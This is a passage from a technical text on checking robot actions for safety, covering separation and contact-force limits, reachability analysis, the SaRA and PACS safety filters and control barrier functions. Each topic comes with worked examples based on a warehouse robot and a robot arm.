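The required separation depends heavily on the robot's reaction time, which Yang and colleagues divide into delays for sensing, perception, model inference, communication and actuation. In their example, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s needs a separation of 1.90 m, and every extra 100 milliseconds of delay adds 0.26 m. For the warehouse robot, the same delay adds 0.28 m. If its brakes had to wait for a model like OpenVLA, which runs about six times a second, the separation would grow by nearly half a metre. A tester that can apply the brakes by itself avoids this increase.

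Engineers can use the formula before they buy hardware. Yang and colleagues consider placing their arm at a workstation with 1.5 m of space, which is less than the required 1.90 m. Slowing the arm to about 0.72 m/s would reduce the required distance to 1.5 m if the other values stayed the same. The engineers could also improve the brakes, move the sensors or add a barrier.

While the robot is working, the tester can rearrange the formula to find the highest permitted speed at the current distance. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a braking rate of 2.5 m/s² and an allowance of 0.25 m. With these values, an arm may move towards a person at up to 1.02 m/s from 1.5 m away, 0.56 m/s from 1 m and about 0.01 m/s from 0.5 m.

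Such low speeds reduce how much work the robot completes. In Parma and colleagues' simulation, an arm that could only slow down along its fixed path averaged 15% of its planned pace and completed 41 laps in 15,000 seconds. An arm that could also steer around the person, using a method covered in the section on barrier functions, completed 994 laps but strayed far from its path.

Assuming a lower human speed makes the separation rule less restrictive but also less cautious. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a maximum human speed of 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With the robot arm moving at 0.3 m/s, the resulting separation is about 0.35 m. If the human speed were 2.0 m/s, the value ISO 13855 sets for a reaching hand, the separation would be about 0.63 m.

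The stopping time of a walking humanoid is hard to determine because it depends on the balance controller and on where the robot is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* uses the longest time measured in tests and presents the result as bounded rather than certified.

### Permitted contact with people

Many jobs bring people closer to an arm than the separation rule would practically allow. The standard offers an alternative called *power and force limiting*, which permits contact if the force and pressure on the body stay below set limits. Hartmann and colleagues report that the limits cover 29 body regions. They distinguish two kinds of contact:

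- In *quasi-static* contact, the robot traps or squeezes a body part that can't move away.
- In *transient* contact, the robot strikes a body part that can recoil.

For quasi-static contact, ISO/TS 15066 sets force limits of 65 newtons for the face, 140 for the chest and 160 for the forearm. The transient limits for most regions are twice as high, so the forearm limit is 320 newtons. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the 2025 standard adopted the contact limits unchanged. The limits are in Annex M, which is informative, so they are formally guidance.

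The contact limits come largely from experiments on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured the force and pressure at which pain began in 100 healthy adults. They tested only slow, sustained contact, so the limits for transient contact rely on a scaling factor. Limits based on the onset of pain should leave some margin before injury, but healthy adults may not represent children or frail older people.

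The company installing a robot tests it by driving it against an instrument that records force and pressure. The instrument's spring and padding imitate the body region. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard requires these measurements for applications that rely on contact limits, but the installer still has to use experience to choose the points where the worst contact could occur.

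A tester needs a limit it can apply before contact, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. Their model treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot's effective mass is m_R, the body part's is m_H, and the spring has the stiffness k of human tissue. As the spring compresses, the two masses reach a common speed. By then they have lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv², where v is their relative speed before impact and

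μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

The spring has stored that energy. At force F it holds F²/(2k), so setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives

v_max = F_max / √(kμ).

ISO/TS 15066 gives the forearm a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 2 kg. The robot's effective mass is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an effective mass of 12 kg. The table shows the resulting speed limits. For a trapped forearm, the reduced mass μ equals the robot's effective mass because the forearm cannot recoil.

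| Robot's effective mass | Forearm free to recoil (320 N) | Forearm trapped (160 N) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 1.46 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| 12 kg | 1.22 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| 100 kg | 1.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

A heavier robot's speed limit is only slightly lower when the forearm can recoil, because the forearm's small mass dominates μ, but the robot's mass matters much more when the forearm is trapped. Zanella and colleagues point out that the standard accounts for trapping by lowering the force limit but does not change the masses in its collision model. They recommend using the trapped case wherever a person can't pull away.

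They also criticise the simple estimate of the robot's mass, because the true value changes with the arm's pose and the direction of impact. The estimate is often too cautious, but in some poses it is too low and permits a dangerous speed.

Pressure needs to be checked separately from force, because the same force produces more pressure over a smaller area. A force of 100 newtons spread over 1 cm² produces a pressure of 100 newtons per cm², but the same force applied through a screwdriver tip with a tenth of that area produces ten times as much. Where pressure is the tighter limit, the permitted speed falls in proportion to the contact area. A robot may therefore have to move much more slowly when holding a tool than when its gripper is empty.

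*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) expresses both the separation rule and the contact rule as limits on the robot's speed, which makes them easy to combine. Parma and colleagues' arm could hardly move under the separation rule when it was half a metre from a person. If engineers had shown that contact at 0.2 m/s was within the limits for every body region the arm could hit, it could continue at that speed. The separation rule would allow it to move faster at greater distances.

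### When contact is the task

A robot has to touch objects to manipulate them, so avoiding collisions may seem the wrong rule for manipulation. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that existing standards are designed to prevent dangerously forceful collisions. As a result, they say, most applications that require contact need fences or similar equipment, which rules out flexible work alongside people. Zanella and colleagues argue that strategies aimed only at avoiding contact are inadequate where people and robots have to touch.

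The standards do not ban all contact, though the objection would be right if they did. Their separation and force rules concern contact with people, so a robot can grip a box without breaking them, and power and force limiting permits some contact with people too. Fences may still be the practical choice for fast robots or sharp tools. Hartmann and colleagues expect separation monitoring or physical barriers to remain the better option for jobs that need higher speeds.

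For manipulation, the tester needs to know which contacts are acceptable. Engineers can give it an *allowed-contact list*, which sets a rule for each pair of things that might touch. A robot that puts jars on a shelf might have these rules:

| Pair | Rule |
|---|---|
| Gripper fingers and jar | Contact allowed from grasp to release, up to 40 N |
| Jar and shelf | Contact allowed while the robot puts the jar down, up to 20 N |
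| Forearm and shelf | No contact, minimum gap 3 cm |
| Any robot part and a person | Separation rule or contact limits |

Each rule becomes a constraint in the usual form, c = d_min − d for a forbidden pair and c = F − F_max for a permitted one, where F is the predicted contact force. The rules also have to change during the task, so that the fingers may touch the jar while grasping it but not knock it over while approaching it.

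The tester can't measure the force before contact, but it can limit the speed at which contact begins. Suppose the gripper has an effective mass of 2 kg, the contact has a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, and the jar is against a wall and cannot move. The formula from the previous section gives a speed limit of 40/√(20,000 × 2) = 0.2 m/s. Setting this limit in advance matters because force can rise too quickly for a monitor to prevent damage, as Fan and colleagues' tests showed.

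*Keep-out regions* are volumes that no part of the robot may enter, even if the list of permitted contacts would otherwise allow it. Engineers might place one around a live cable or where a person's head is likely to be.

These rules still miss some kinds of harm. The list has no entry for objects the engineers never considered. If the tester forbids contact with them, the robot can't clear them out of its way, but if the tester permits it, the robot may break something fragile. Force can also pass through a chain of objects. For example, a robot may be allowed to push a box with 30 newtons while the box traps someone's hand against a shelf. To prevent this, the tester also has to check the contacts made by anything the robot pushes or carries.

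An allowed-contact list also relies on the state estimate. Gao and colleagues mention the danger of grasping at an outdated location. If someone has moved the jar and is resting a hand where it stood, a tester using the jar's old position would permit the gripper to close on the hand.

Some harm has little to do with force or distance. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that mixes incompatible cleaning agents, and Alt and colleagues describe one that hands a knife to a toddler. A robot could do either without entering a keep-out region or exceeding a force limit.

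## Reachability: can the robot do it, and where could it lead

*Reachability* has two meanings in robotics. A position is reachable if the robot's joints and motors can take it there, and a state is reachable if the robot, a person or an object could be in it after a given time. A tester has to check both, because a shelf may be too high for the arm, and a motion the arm performs easily may leave it moving too fast to stop.

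### Joints, speeds and torques

Proposers often specify where the gripper should go, but motors turn joints. *Inverse kinematics* is the calculation that converts a gripper position into joint angles. Suppose an arm has two segments, 0.5 m and 0.4 m long, and moves in a plane. To put the gripper at a distance r from the shoulder, the elbow has to bend by an angle θ, where θ is zero for a straight arm and

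cos θ = (r² − 0.5² − 0.4²) / (2 × 0.5 × 0.4).

At r = 0.7 m the right-hand side is 0.2, so the elbow bends by 78°. At r = 1 m it is 1.475. No angle has a cosine above 1, so the tester rejects the position as out of reach. Joint limits rule out more positions. If the elbow can bend by at most 70°, the gripper can reach 0.8 m but not 0.7 m, because closer positions require a sharper bend.

Moving between two reachable positions can require a joint to turn faster than it can. To push the gripper straight outwards at 0.5 m/s, the elbow must turn at 1.8 radians per second when the gripper is 0.7 m from the shoulder. At 0.89 m, where the arm is nearly straight, it must turn at 7.5 radians per second. An elbow limited to 2 radians per second could therefore start the movement at 0.5 m/s but couldn't maintain that speed to the end.

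Motors also have a maximum torque, or turning force. Holding a 3 kg box 0.9 m from the shoulder takes 3 × 9.81 × 0.9 = 26.5 newton-metres, in addition to the torque that supports the arm itself. If the box actually weighs 5 kg, it takes 44 newton-metres. *A New Approach to Time-Optimal Path Parameterization based on Reachability Analysis* (2017) points out that a motion planned within the limits for the assumed load may exceed them for the actual load. This is most likely for the fastest possible motion, which is always at one or more of its limits. The paper proposes requiring the motion to stay within the limits for every load in a given range.

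A simulator can apply such limits together with collision checks. *ModuLoop* (Yoon, Lee and Sim, 2026) uses one to check positions that a language model, GPT-4o, proposes for camera calibration. In this task, an arm holds a marker in front of a camera at many positions so that software can work out where the camera is relative to the arm. An inverse-kinematics filter first discards proposed positions that have no solution. The simulator then moves a virtual arm to each remaining position and labels it reachable, collision or unreachable. The labels go into the model's next prompt, and the loop continues until there are enough reachable positions.

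Yoon and colleagues compared three ways of finding reachable positions for a small arm, the UR3. Calculating them from the arm's dimensions and joint limits was accurate for 56.67% of positions. Also checking the inverse kinematics on the physical robot raised the figure to 83.33%, and simulation reached 100%. These percentages would fit a sample of only 30 positions, in which case the simulation's true error rate could still be nearly 10%. A simulator also detects collisions only with objects included in its model.

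Plans with several steps need a further check, because each step has preconditions. Suppose a robot with one gripper plans to pick up a box, open a door and carry the box through. Opening the door requires an empty gripper, but after the first step the gripper holds the box. To find the problem, the tester goes through the plan in order, checking each step's preconditions and then updating its description of the world with that step's effects. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, calls this *symbolic feasibility*. It adds that rule-based checks are only as credible as the state estimates and physical assumptions they use. If the tester's description wrongly lists the door as open, the tester will pass the plan.

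### Could the predicted motion exist?

Some learned models output predicted states as well as commands. A *world model*, for instance, predicts how the robot's state would change if it carried out a series of actions. Or (2026), in *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?*, proposes a gate that checks such output before the robot acts on it. A predicted motion is *physically admissible* if some sequence of commands within the robot's limits could have produced all of its states. The gate tests four conditions:

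- *Flow consistency.* Predicting ten steps ahead in one go must give the same result as predicting four steps and then six more from there.
- *Recursive reachability.* The robot must be able to get from every predicted state to every later one in the time between them.
- *Bounded growth.* Speed, acceleration and higher rates of change must stay within limits over the whole motion.
- *Learned dynamics consistency.* A separate learned model predicts each next state from the current state and the action. The proposed next state must be close to this prediction, relative to the model's own uncertainty.

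Suppose a proposal moves the warehouse robot 1 m from a standstill in half a second. If the robot can accelerate at 1.6 m/s², it can cover at most ½ × 1.6 × 0.5² = 0.2 m in that time, so the proposal fails recursive reachability. Now suppose another proposal shows the robot drifting smoothly to the left while its wheels receive commands to turn right. It might pass recursive reachability and the growth limits, but it would fail the dynamics condition because those commands don't produce that motion.

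For each condition, the gate measures a residual and divides it by the permitted value. The score is the worst of the ratios:

S = max{Δ_R/ε_R, E/B, Δ_D/ε_D, Δ_F/ε_F}.

Here Δ_R, Δ_D and Δ_F are the residuals for reachability, dynamics and flow, E measures growth, and ε_R, ε_D, ε_F and B are their limits. The gate rejects the proposal if S exceeds a threshold, which can be 1 if engineers have certified the limits. With ratios of 0.4, 0.7, 1.8 and 0.2, S is 1.8 and the gate reports the dynamics condition as the reason. Averaging the ratios would give about 0.78 and hide the violation.

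Or tested the gate on PushT, a set of recordings of a robot pushing an object across a table. The robot's state was two position coordinates, and each proposal covered 32 steps. To create invalid proposals, Or altered real recordings in six ways, such as delaying the motion relative to the commands or reversing some of the commands. The measure was AUC, the probability that an invalid proposal scores worse than a valid one, where 0.5 is chance. In a second experiment, a program replayed proposals and replaced any that the gate rejected with a normal action chunk.

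| Check | AUC | Invalid proposals stopped | Valid proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability and growth only (kinematic) | 0.592 | – | – |
| Full gate | 0.957 | 87.7% | 8.5% |
| Dynamics condition only | 0.972 | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| One-step prediction error | 0.982 | 89.2% | 4.7% |

The kinematic conditions did little better than chance. Two of the six alterations changed the commands but not the positions, so no check on positions alone could have found them. A smooth, feasible path is therefore poor evidence that the robot will follow it.

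On this task, the full gate was worse at stopping invalid proposals than prediction error alone, which is one of its components. This is probably because the gate's score is the maximum over its conditions, so a false alarm from one weak condition becomes a false alarm of the whole gate. However, the full gate also identifies which condition failed, which helps a planner choose a different proposal. The kinematic conditions might also be more useful on another robot, because a certified speed limit still holds in situations that the learned model was not trained on.

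Because Or constructed the violations, the ranking may not carry over to the errors that real policies make. Most of the alterations broke the link between commands and motion, which is what prediction error measures. The limits came from the recordings rather than the robot's specifications, and the test used no physical robot. Or describes the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. A proposal can pass all four and still drive the robot into a wall, because the robot is physically capable of that motion.

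### Where the robot could be next

No motion turns out exactly as planned. The *forward reachable set* contains every state that the robot could be in after a given time, allowing for errors in the state estimate and for disturbances such as an uneven floor. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, define it in essence as

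R(t) = {x(t; x₀, u, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀, u ∈ U, w ∈ W}.

Here x(t; x₀, u, w) is the state at time t if the robot starts at x₀, receives the commands u and meets the disturbance w. The sets X₀, U and W contain all possible starting states, commands and disturbances. If the plan is fixed, the commands are already known, so the reachable set is much smaller.

In general, nobody can compute this set exactly, so safety checks use an *over-approximation*, a simpler and larger set that contains it. If the larger set doesn't overlap any obstacle, the true set doesn't either. A check that passes only such motions won't pass one that could end in a collision, provided that its assumptions hold.

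As with the simple shapes used in collision checks, the drawback is more false rejections. Suppose that in half a second the centre of the warehouse robot will be somewhere in a strip 11 cm long and 4 cm wide. The smallest disc around this strip has a radius of nearly 6 cm. Suppose also that the robot's centre must stay out of a zone that begins 4 cm to the side of the strip's lengthwise middle line. The strip misses the zone by 2 cm, but the disc overlaps it, so a tester that uses the disc will reject a safe motion.

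Longer time intervals increase the surplus, because one shape has to enclose the robot's whole motion during the interval. Shorter intervals reduce it but require more tests. For arms that follow a fixed trajectory, *LARC* (2026) halves an interval only when its test is inconclusive. This took 105 tests for a recorded motion near a shelf, whereas dividing the whole motion equally finely would have taken 512.

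### When it is already too late

Forward sets start from the robot's present state, but engineers can also work backwards from a forbidden outcome. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the *backward reachable tube* as the set of all states from which the robot, under the worst disturbance, will reach that outcome within a given time whatever it does. The remaining states form the safe set for that period.

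*Hamilton–Jacobi analysis* computes these sets. It starts with a function l(x) that measures how far a state x is from the forbidden outcome, and is zero or negative once the outcome has occurred. The *value function* V then gives the smallest distance that will occur between now, t, and the end of the period, T, if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

V(x, t) = inf_w sup_u min_{t ≤ τ ≤ T} l(x(τ)).

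The robot can stay safe from x if V is positive, but it can't guarantee this if V is zero or negative. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) treats the problem as a game between the controller and the disturbance. The disturbance may respond to the controller's current move but not to its future ones. A gust of wind doesn't actually respond to the controller, but this assumption ensures that the result covers the worst gust for the chosen command.

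Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, give the equation that V must satisfy:

min{∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w), l(x) − V} = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

The function f describes how the state changes under a command and a disturbance. The second term in the braces can't be negative, so V is never larger than the present distance. If V is smaller, the closest approach still lies ahead. The first term must then be zero, so V stays constant as long as both players make their best moves. A computer solves the equation backwards from time T, when V equals l because no time remains.

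The warehouse robot provides a case that can be solved by hand. Let d be the distance to an obstacle and v the robot's speed, with l = d, braking rate a and no delay or disturbance. The best action is to brake fully, which takes v²/(2a). Over a period long enough for the robot to stop,

V = d − v²/(2a).

This satisfies the equation. With full braking, d falls at the rate v and the required braking distance falls at the same rate, so V is constant, and V is never larger than d. The edge of the safe set is where V = 0:

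d = v²/(2a) = 1.2²/(2 × 1.6) = 0.45 m.

At 0.50 m, V is 5 cm and the robot still has some choice of action. At 0.45 m, it must brake fully. At 0.40 m, it will hit the obstacle at 0.4 m/s even with full braking. An ordinary collision check on the robot's present position would find a gap of 40 cm and report no collision.

If the brakes act only after a delay τ, the robot covers a further vτ first, so the edge moves out to

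d = vτ + v²/(2a) = 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75 m.

Adding the 0.2 m margin gives the stopping distance of 0.95 m from the collision section. A tester that ignored the delay would classify the robot as safe at 0.6 m, with 15 cm to spare, but the robot would travel 0.3 m before it began to brake and would hit the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s. Disturbances also move the edge. If dust on the floor could put the braking rate anywhere from 1.2 to 1.6 m/s², the analysis must use 1.2 m/s², which puts the edge without delay at 0.6 m.

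Most robots are too complicated for V to be worked out by hand, so a computer divides the state space into a grid and calculates V at each point. With 100 values for each variable, the two variables in the example need 10,000 points. An arm with six joints has twelve variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so it needs 10²⁴ points. At a billion points per second, one pass would take more than 30 million years. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some problems into smaller ones, and these methods produced results for drone models with six and ten variables. Neural networks, covered in a later section on learned criteria, can approximate V for larger systems.

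For small systems, engineers compute V in advance and store it. The tester then only looks up the value of the state that a proposal leads to. If the value is well above zero, the tester passes the proposal. If it is close to zero, the tester substitutes the controller's best move.

The lookup relies on an estimate of the robot's state. When the estimate reaches the edge of the safe set, the true state may already be outside. Paudel and Borquez point out that an ordinary margin may not correct for this error, because its size changes as the robot moves and receives new measurements. They therefore include the estimate's uncertainty among the variables. This nearly eliminated collisions in their simulations but made the problem larger, since describing the uncertainty in three variables adds six variables to the problem.

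### Motions that all end in a stop

*Reachability-based trajectory design* avoids the giant grid by limiting which motions the robot may use. *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (Holmes, Kousik and colleagues, 2020) applies it to arms with a method called ARMTD. In every permitted motion, each joint accelerates or slows at a constant rate k for a short planning period, then brakes to a stop. The motions differ only in the starting speed and k.

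Before the robot is in use, a computer works out the reachable set of each joint for the whole family of motions. This is manageable because it handles one joint at a time. While the robot is working, the method repeats four steps:

1. It combines the stored sets of the joints into the space that the whole arm could sweep through, as a function of the values of k.
2. It finds which values could bring the arm into contact with an obstacle and excludes them.
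3. It chooses the best remaining values for the task.
4. If it finds none before the time limit, the arm continues with its previous plan, which ends in a stop.

The fourth step is the fail-safe rule from the section on the tester. A version for the warehouse robot has only one k. If the robot moves at 1.2 m/s, changes speed at the rate k for half a second and then brakes at 1.6 m/s², it covers

D(k) = 1.2 × 0.5 + ½k × 0.5² + (1.2 + 0.5k)²/(2 × 1.6).

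Holding the speed (k = 0) takes 1.05 m. If only 0.9 m of floor is free, D(k) must be at most 0.9 m, so k can be no higher than about −0.32 m/s². The robot may continue for half a second, but it must slow down during that time. A tester that could only accept or refuse the original proposal would have made the robot brake immediately.

In Holmes and colleagues' tests, the arm never crashed in simulation or on hardware. The obstacles were stationary, and the method assumed that measurements of their positions and sizes erred on the cautious side. The method can also miss a safe motion outside the family of motions it searches, in which case the arm stops unnecessarily.

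ARMTD plans the movement of the joints without calculating the forces, so it assumes that the arm follows its plan closely. That is a problem if the arm picks up something of unknown weight. *Can't Touch This* (Michaux, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor, ARMOUR, that accounts for uncertainty in the mass and inertia of the load and of the arm. It combines the planner with a controller that keeps the arm near the plan despite this uncertainty. The project's page lists joint torque limits among the constraints.

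An arm can avoid obstacles and still lose the object it is carrying. *Serving Time* (2023) compared ARMOUR with an extension called WAITR on a real arm carrying a loose object on a tray. With ARMOUR, the arm avoided the obstacles but the object slid off. WAITR adds constraints that keep the object in place. It also succeeded when the experimenters removed 28 grams from a cup without updating the model. That was 4.73% of the object's mass, just inside the 5% variation that WAITR was configured to handle. Warehouse boxes vary far more in mass, and allowing for a wider range would leave the arm fewer permitted motions.

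### Where a person could be

A robot's plan limits where it can go, but the movements of a person next to it aren't known in advance. In *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance*, Pereira and Althoff note that the space the person might occupy therefore grows very fast and is hard to bound tightly in real time.

SaRA, a free software tool, computes this space from the measured positions of a person's joints. Schepp, Thumm and colleagues, in *SaRA*, enclose each body part in a *capsule*, a cylinder with rounded ends, or in a ball. The shape grows with time. If a hand could move in any direction at up to v_max, it lies within a ball of radius

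r(t) = r_hand + δ + v_max t,

where r_hand is 0.205 m and δ, the measurement error, is 4 mm. The developers set v_max to 2 m/s.

The time t must cover the robot's delay and its braking time. In Schepp and colleagues' experiments, the delay was 0.01 seconds and the average braking time was 0.187 seconds, which gives a ball with a radius of 0.60 m. The longest braking time, 0.528 seconds, gives a radius of 1.29 m. A robot that can stop quickly can therefore work much closer to people.

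SaRA computes two other versions of the set. One uses the hand's current velocity and a maximum acceleration of 50 m/s². For a hand at rest, this version is smaller for about the first 0.08 seconds but becomes far larger afterwards. The other uses the length of the person's arm, which limits how far the hand can get from the shoulder. Each version contains every position that the hand could reach under its assumption. If any of them doesn't overlap the robot, the hand can't touch it, so the tester can use whichever is smallest at the time.

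Under this rule, the robot must be able to stop before anyone can touch it. The tester applies the fail-safe rule again and passes a step only if the space the arm would sweep through, including while braking, stays clear of the space the person could reach until the arm stops. The separation formula in the collision section applies the same rule along a straight line.

In the experiments, participants approached the arm slowly, threw punches at it, moved their heads towards it and put down a box beside it. The arm stopped before every potential collision. Computing and checking the sets took at most 98 microseconds, while ordinary robot controllers send a command every 500 to 4,000 microseconds. However, the guarantee depends on the speed limit, because a hand that moved faster than 2 m/s for long enough could leave the ball. The positions came from motion-capture markers, which people don't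 wear in a warehouse.

Stopping before any contact is too strict for some work. Thumm and colleagues extended the method into SARA shield, which lets the arm keep moving if its kinetic energy would be too low to injure the body part it might touch. The shield uses the reachable sets to check whether the arm could trap that body part against something, and applies a lower energy limit if so. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to the recorded motions of a deployed factory robot. The robot's peak energy was 0.295 joules, below a limit of 0.49 joules for blunt contact with a hand.

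People rarely move at full speed in the worst possible direction. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) therefore replaces the worst-case sets with predictions from camera images, plus an error margin calibrated on earlier data. The resulting guarantee holds with a chosen probability, instead of covering every movement below a speed limit.

### Braking on the policy's own path

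Many learned policies are *diffusion policies*, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into an action chunk. They do well in situations that resemble their training data but may behave unpredictably elsewhere. A *safety filter* tests actions and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. If it steers the arm away from a person, the arm may end up somewhere that never occurred in the demonstrations, and the policy may be unable to continue the task from there.

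*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., ICRA 2026) proposes a filter that changes only the timing of the robot's planned motion. The *path-consistent safety filter* (PACS) turns an action chunk into a smooth trajectory through the intended positions, within the robot's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. A thousand times a second, it uses SaRA to check whether the arm can safely take the next step and then brake along the same path. If the check fails, the arm brakes without leaving the path.

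The arm therefore passes only through positions that the policy has chosen. Römer and colleagues also left speed out of the policy's inputs, which are camera images and joint angles. These inputs don't show whether the arm is moving slowly or quickly, so a pause doesn't create a situation unfamiliar to the policy.

They tested PACS on a real arm in three tasks with people:

- In *sorting*, the robot put red blocks in a box while a person took the green ones. The arm had to be at rest before any contact was possible.
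- In *handover*, the robot took a block from a person's hand. The energy limit was 0.265 joules, or 0.014 if the arm could trap the hand.
- In *feeding*, the robot put a fork into a mouth and withdrew it. The limit was 0.001 joules, based on the eye. The measured runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

Each figure in the table comes from 30 runs. SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action policy.

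| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with PACS | Time in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

No run with PACS had a violation, and every run without it had at least one. A violation in this test means a person could have touched the arm while it had too much energy, so the last column doesn't show how often the robot hit anyone. Success differed by a single run in each case, which is consistent with the filter having no effect on the task.

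In the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also tried a filter based on control barrier functions (covered in the next section), which pushes the arm away from danger. The robot succeeded in 43% of runs with this filter, compared with 80% with PACS. The recorded paths show that the filter often pushed the arm into areas outside the training data, from which the policy failed to recover. PACS also took less time per check, 0.20 milliseconds compared with 0.64.

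The gap was even wider in simulation, where three tasks with a moving ball gave average success rates of 4% for the barrier filter and 69% for PACS under the same no-contact rule. With the filtering switched off but the same trajectory software in use, the rate was 70%, so the braking itself lowered success by only about one percentage point. But the policy's original controller had reached 91%. Römer and colleagues attribute most of this drop to small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles, which mattered most in the task that needed the most precision. Engineers who add such a filter to an existing policy should therefore measure the effect of the conversion too.

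These results seem to contradict those of Parma and colleagues, whose arm completed far more laps when it could steer around the person than when it could only slow down along its path. Their arm followed a programmed path and could return to it after a detour, which a learned policy may be unable to do. How long the person stays in the way also matters. In the sorting task, the person took a block and withdrew, so the arm could soon continue. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for such moving obstacles. If a pallet blocks the path, an arm that can only brake will stay stopped until someone moves the pallet or the policy proposes another path.

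## Barrier functions: correcting an action instead of refusing it

A filter that can change a robot's direction as well as slow it down has many safe commands to choose from, so it needs a rule for choosing one. Most such filters limit how fast the robot's safety margin may shrink, then choose the permitted command closest to the proposed one. Parma and colleagues used this method to steer a robot arm around a person.

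### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Let x be the robot's state and u its command, and suppose the state changes according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f describes how the state changes without a command and g describes the command's effect. Let h be a smooth function that is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call h a *control barrier function* if every state has at least one available command that satisfies

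dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive number called the *gain*. The condition then becomes

dh/dt + γh ≥ 0.

If the robot always satisfies this condition, h shrinks no faster than exponential decay at rate γ: h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). With an initial margin of 0.35 m and a gain γ of 2 per second, at least about 0.13 m remains after half a second and 0.05 m after one second. A margin that starts positive stays positive, so a robot that starts inside the safe set never leaves it. A set with this property is called *forward invariant*.

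Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a robot stays in the safe set if h does not decrease at the set's edge. This condition doesn't require the robot to slow down before it reaches the edge. Some later methods required that h never decrease anywhere, which is too strict, because a robot driving towards a wall 50 m away would have to brake fully. The condition with α lets the robot use its margin, but more slowly as less of it remains. Ames and colleagues also report a converse for closed and bounded safe sets. If some controller can keep the robot inside such a set, h satisfies the condition there.

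### The robot in the aisle

For the warehouse robot, a suitable function is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance,

h = d − v²/(2a),

which is zero at the edge of the safe set found in the reachability section. Ames and colleagues give a general recipe that leads to the same function. Engineers choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and define h as the smallest clearance that would occur during it.

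If u is the robot's acceleration, d falls at the rate v and the braking distance changes at the rate vu/a, so

dh/dt = −v − vu/a.

Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

At 0.8 m from the obstacle and 1.2 m/s, with a = 1.6 m/s², h is 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35 m. With a gain of 2, the highest permitted acceleration is

1.6 × (2 × 0.35/1.2 − 1) = −0.67 m/s².

A proposal to speed up at 0.5 m/s² therefore becomes braking at 0.67 m/s², well below the 1.6 m/s² the brakes can deliver. A proposal to brake at 1 m/s² passes unchanged.

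This version leaves out the reaction delay and the 0.2 m margin. Including both would give h = 0.8 − 0.95 = −0.15 m, so the robot should already be braking fully.

The gain determines how early the filter acts:

| Gain (per second) | Highest permitted acceleration at 0.8 m | Distance at which the filter starts to slow a robot holding 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.13 m/s² | 1.65 m |
| 2 | −0.67 m/s² | 1.05 m |
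| 5 | +0.73 m/s² | 0.69 m |
| 10 | +3.07 m/s² | 0.57 m |

With a gain of 5, the filter would allow the proposed acceleration of 0.5 m/s², and the robot would brake harder later. At the edge, where h = 0, the limit is −1.6 m/s² for every gain, which the brakes can just achieve. Every gain in the table is therefore safe in theory, but a high gain leaves less room for errors because the robot holds each command until the next one arrives. With a gain of 10 and a rate of 20 commands a second, one command can use up roughly half of the remaining margin before the filter checks again.

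The plain distance d would not work as h for this robot, because d changes at the rate −v, which doesn't depend on the acceleration. Ames and colleagues describe *exponential* barrier functions for such cases, which limit a combination of the distance and its first and second derivatives. These functions don't account for the robot's braking limit unless engineers add it. For example, one choice of constants would require braking at 1.73 m/s² in the aisle, more than the robot can do.

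### The nearest permitted command

The filter finds its command by solving

minimise ½‖u − u_p‖² subject to dh/dt + γh ≥ 0,

where u_p is the proposed command. The objective is a square and the constraint is linear in u, so this is a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that computers solve very quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control, where a car holds the driver's chosen speed unless that would bring it too close to the car ahead.

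In the aisle example, u is a single number, so the filter outputs the lower of the proposal and the limit. A gripper can move in several directions, and the filter changes only the part of its motion that reduces h. Suppose a gripper is 5 cm from a vase and the commands are velocities, so h can be the distance itself. With a gain of 2, the gripper may approach at no more than 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 m/s. If the policy proposes 0.24 m/s towards the vase and 0.18 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.10 m/s and keeps the sideways speed, so the gripper slides past the vase.

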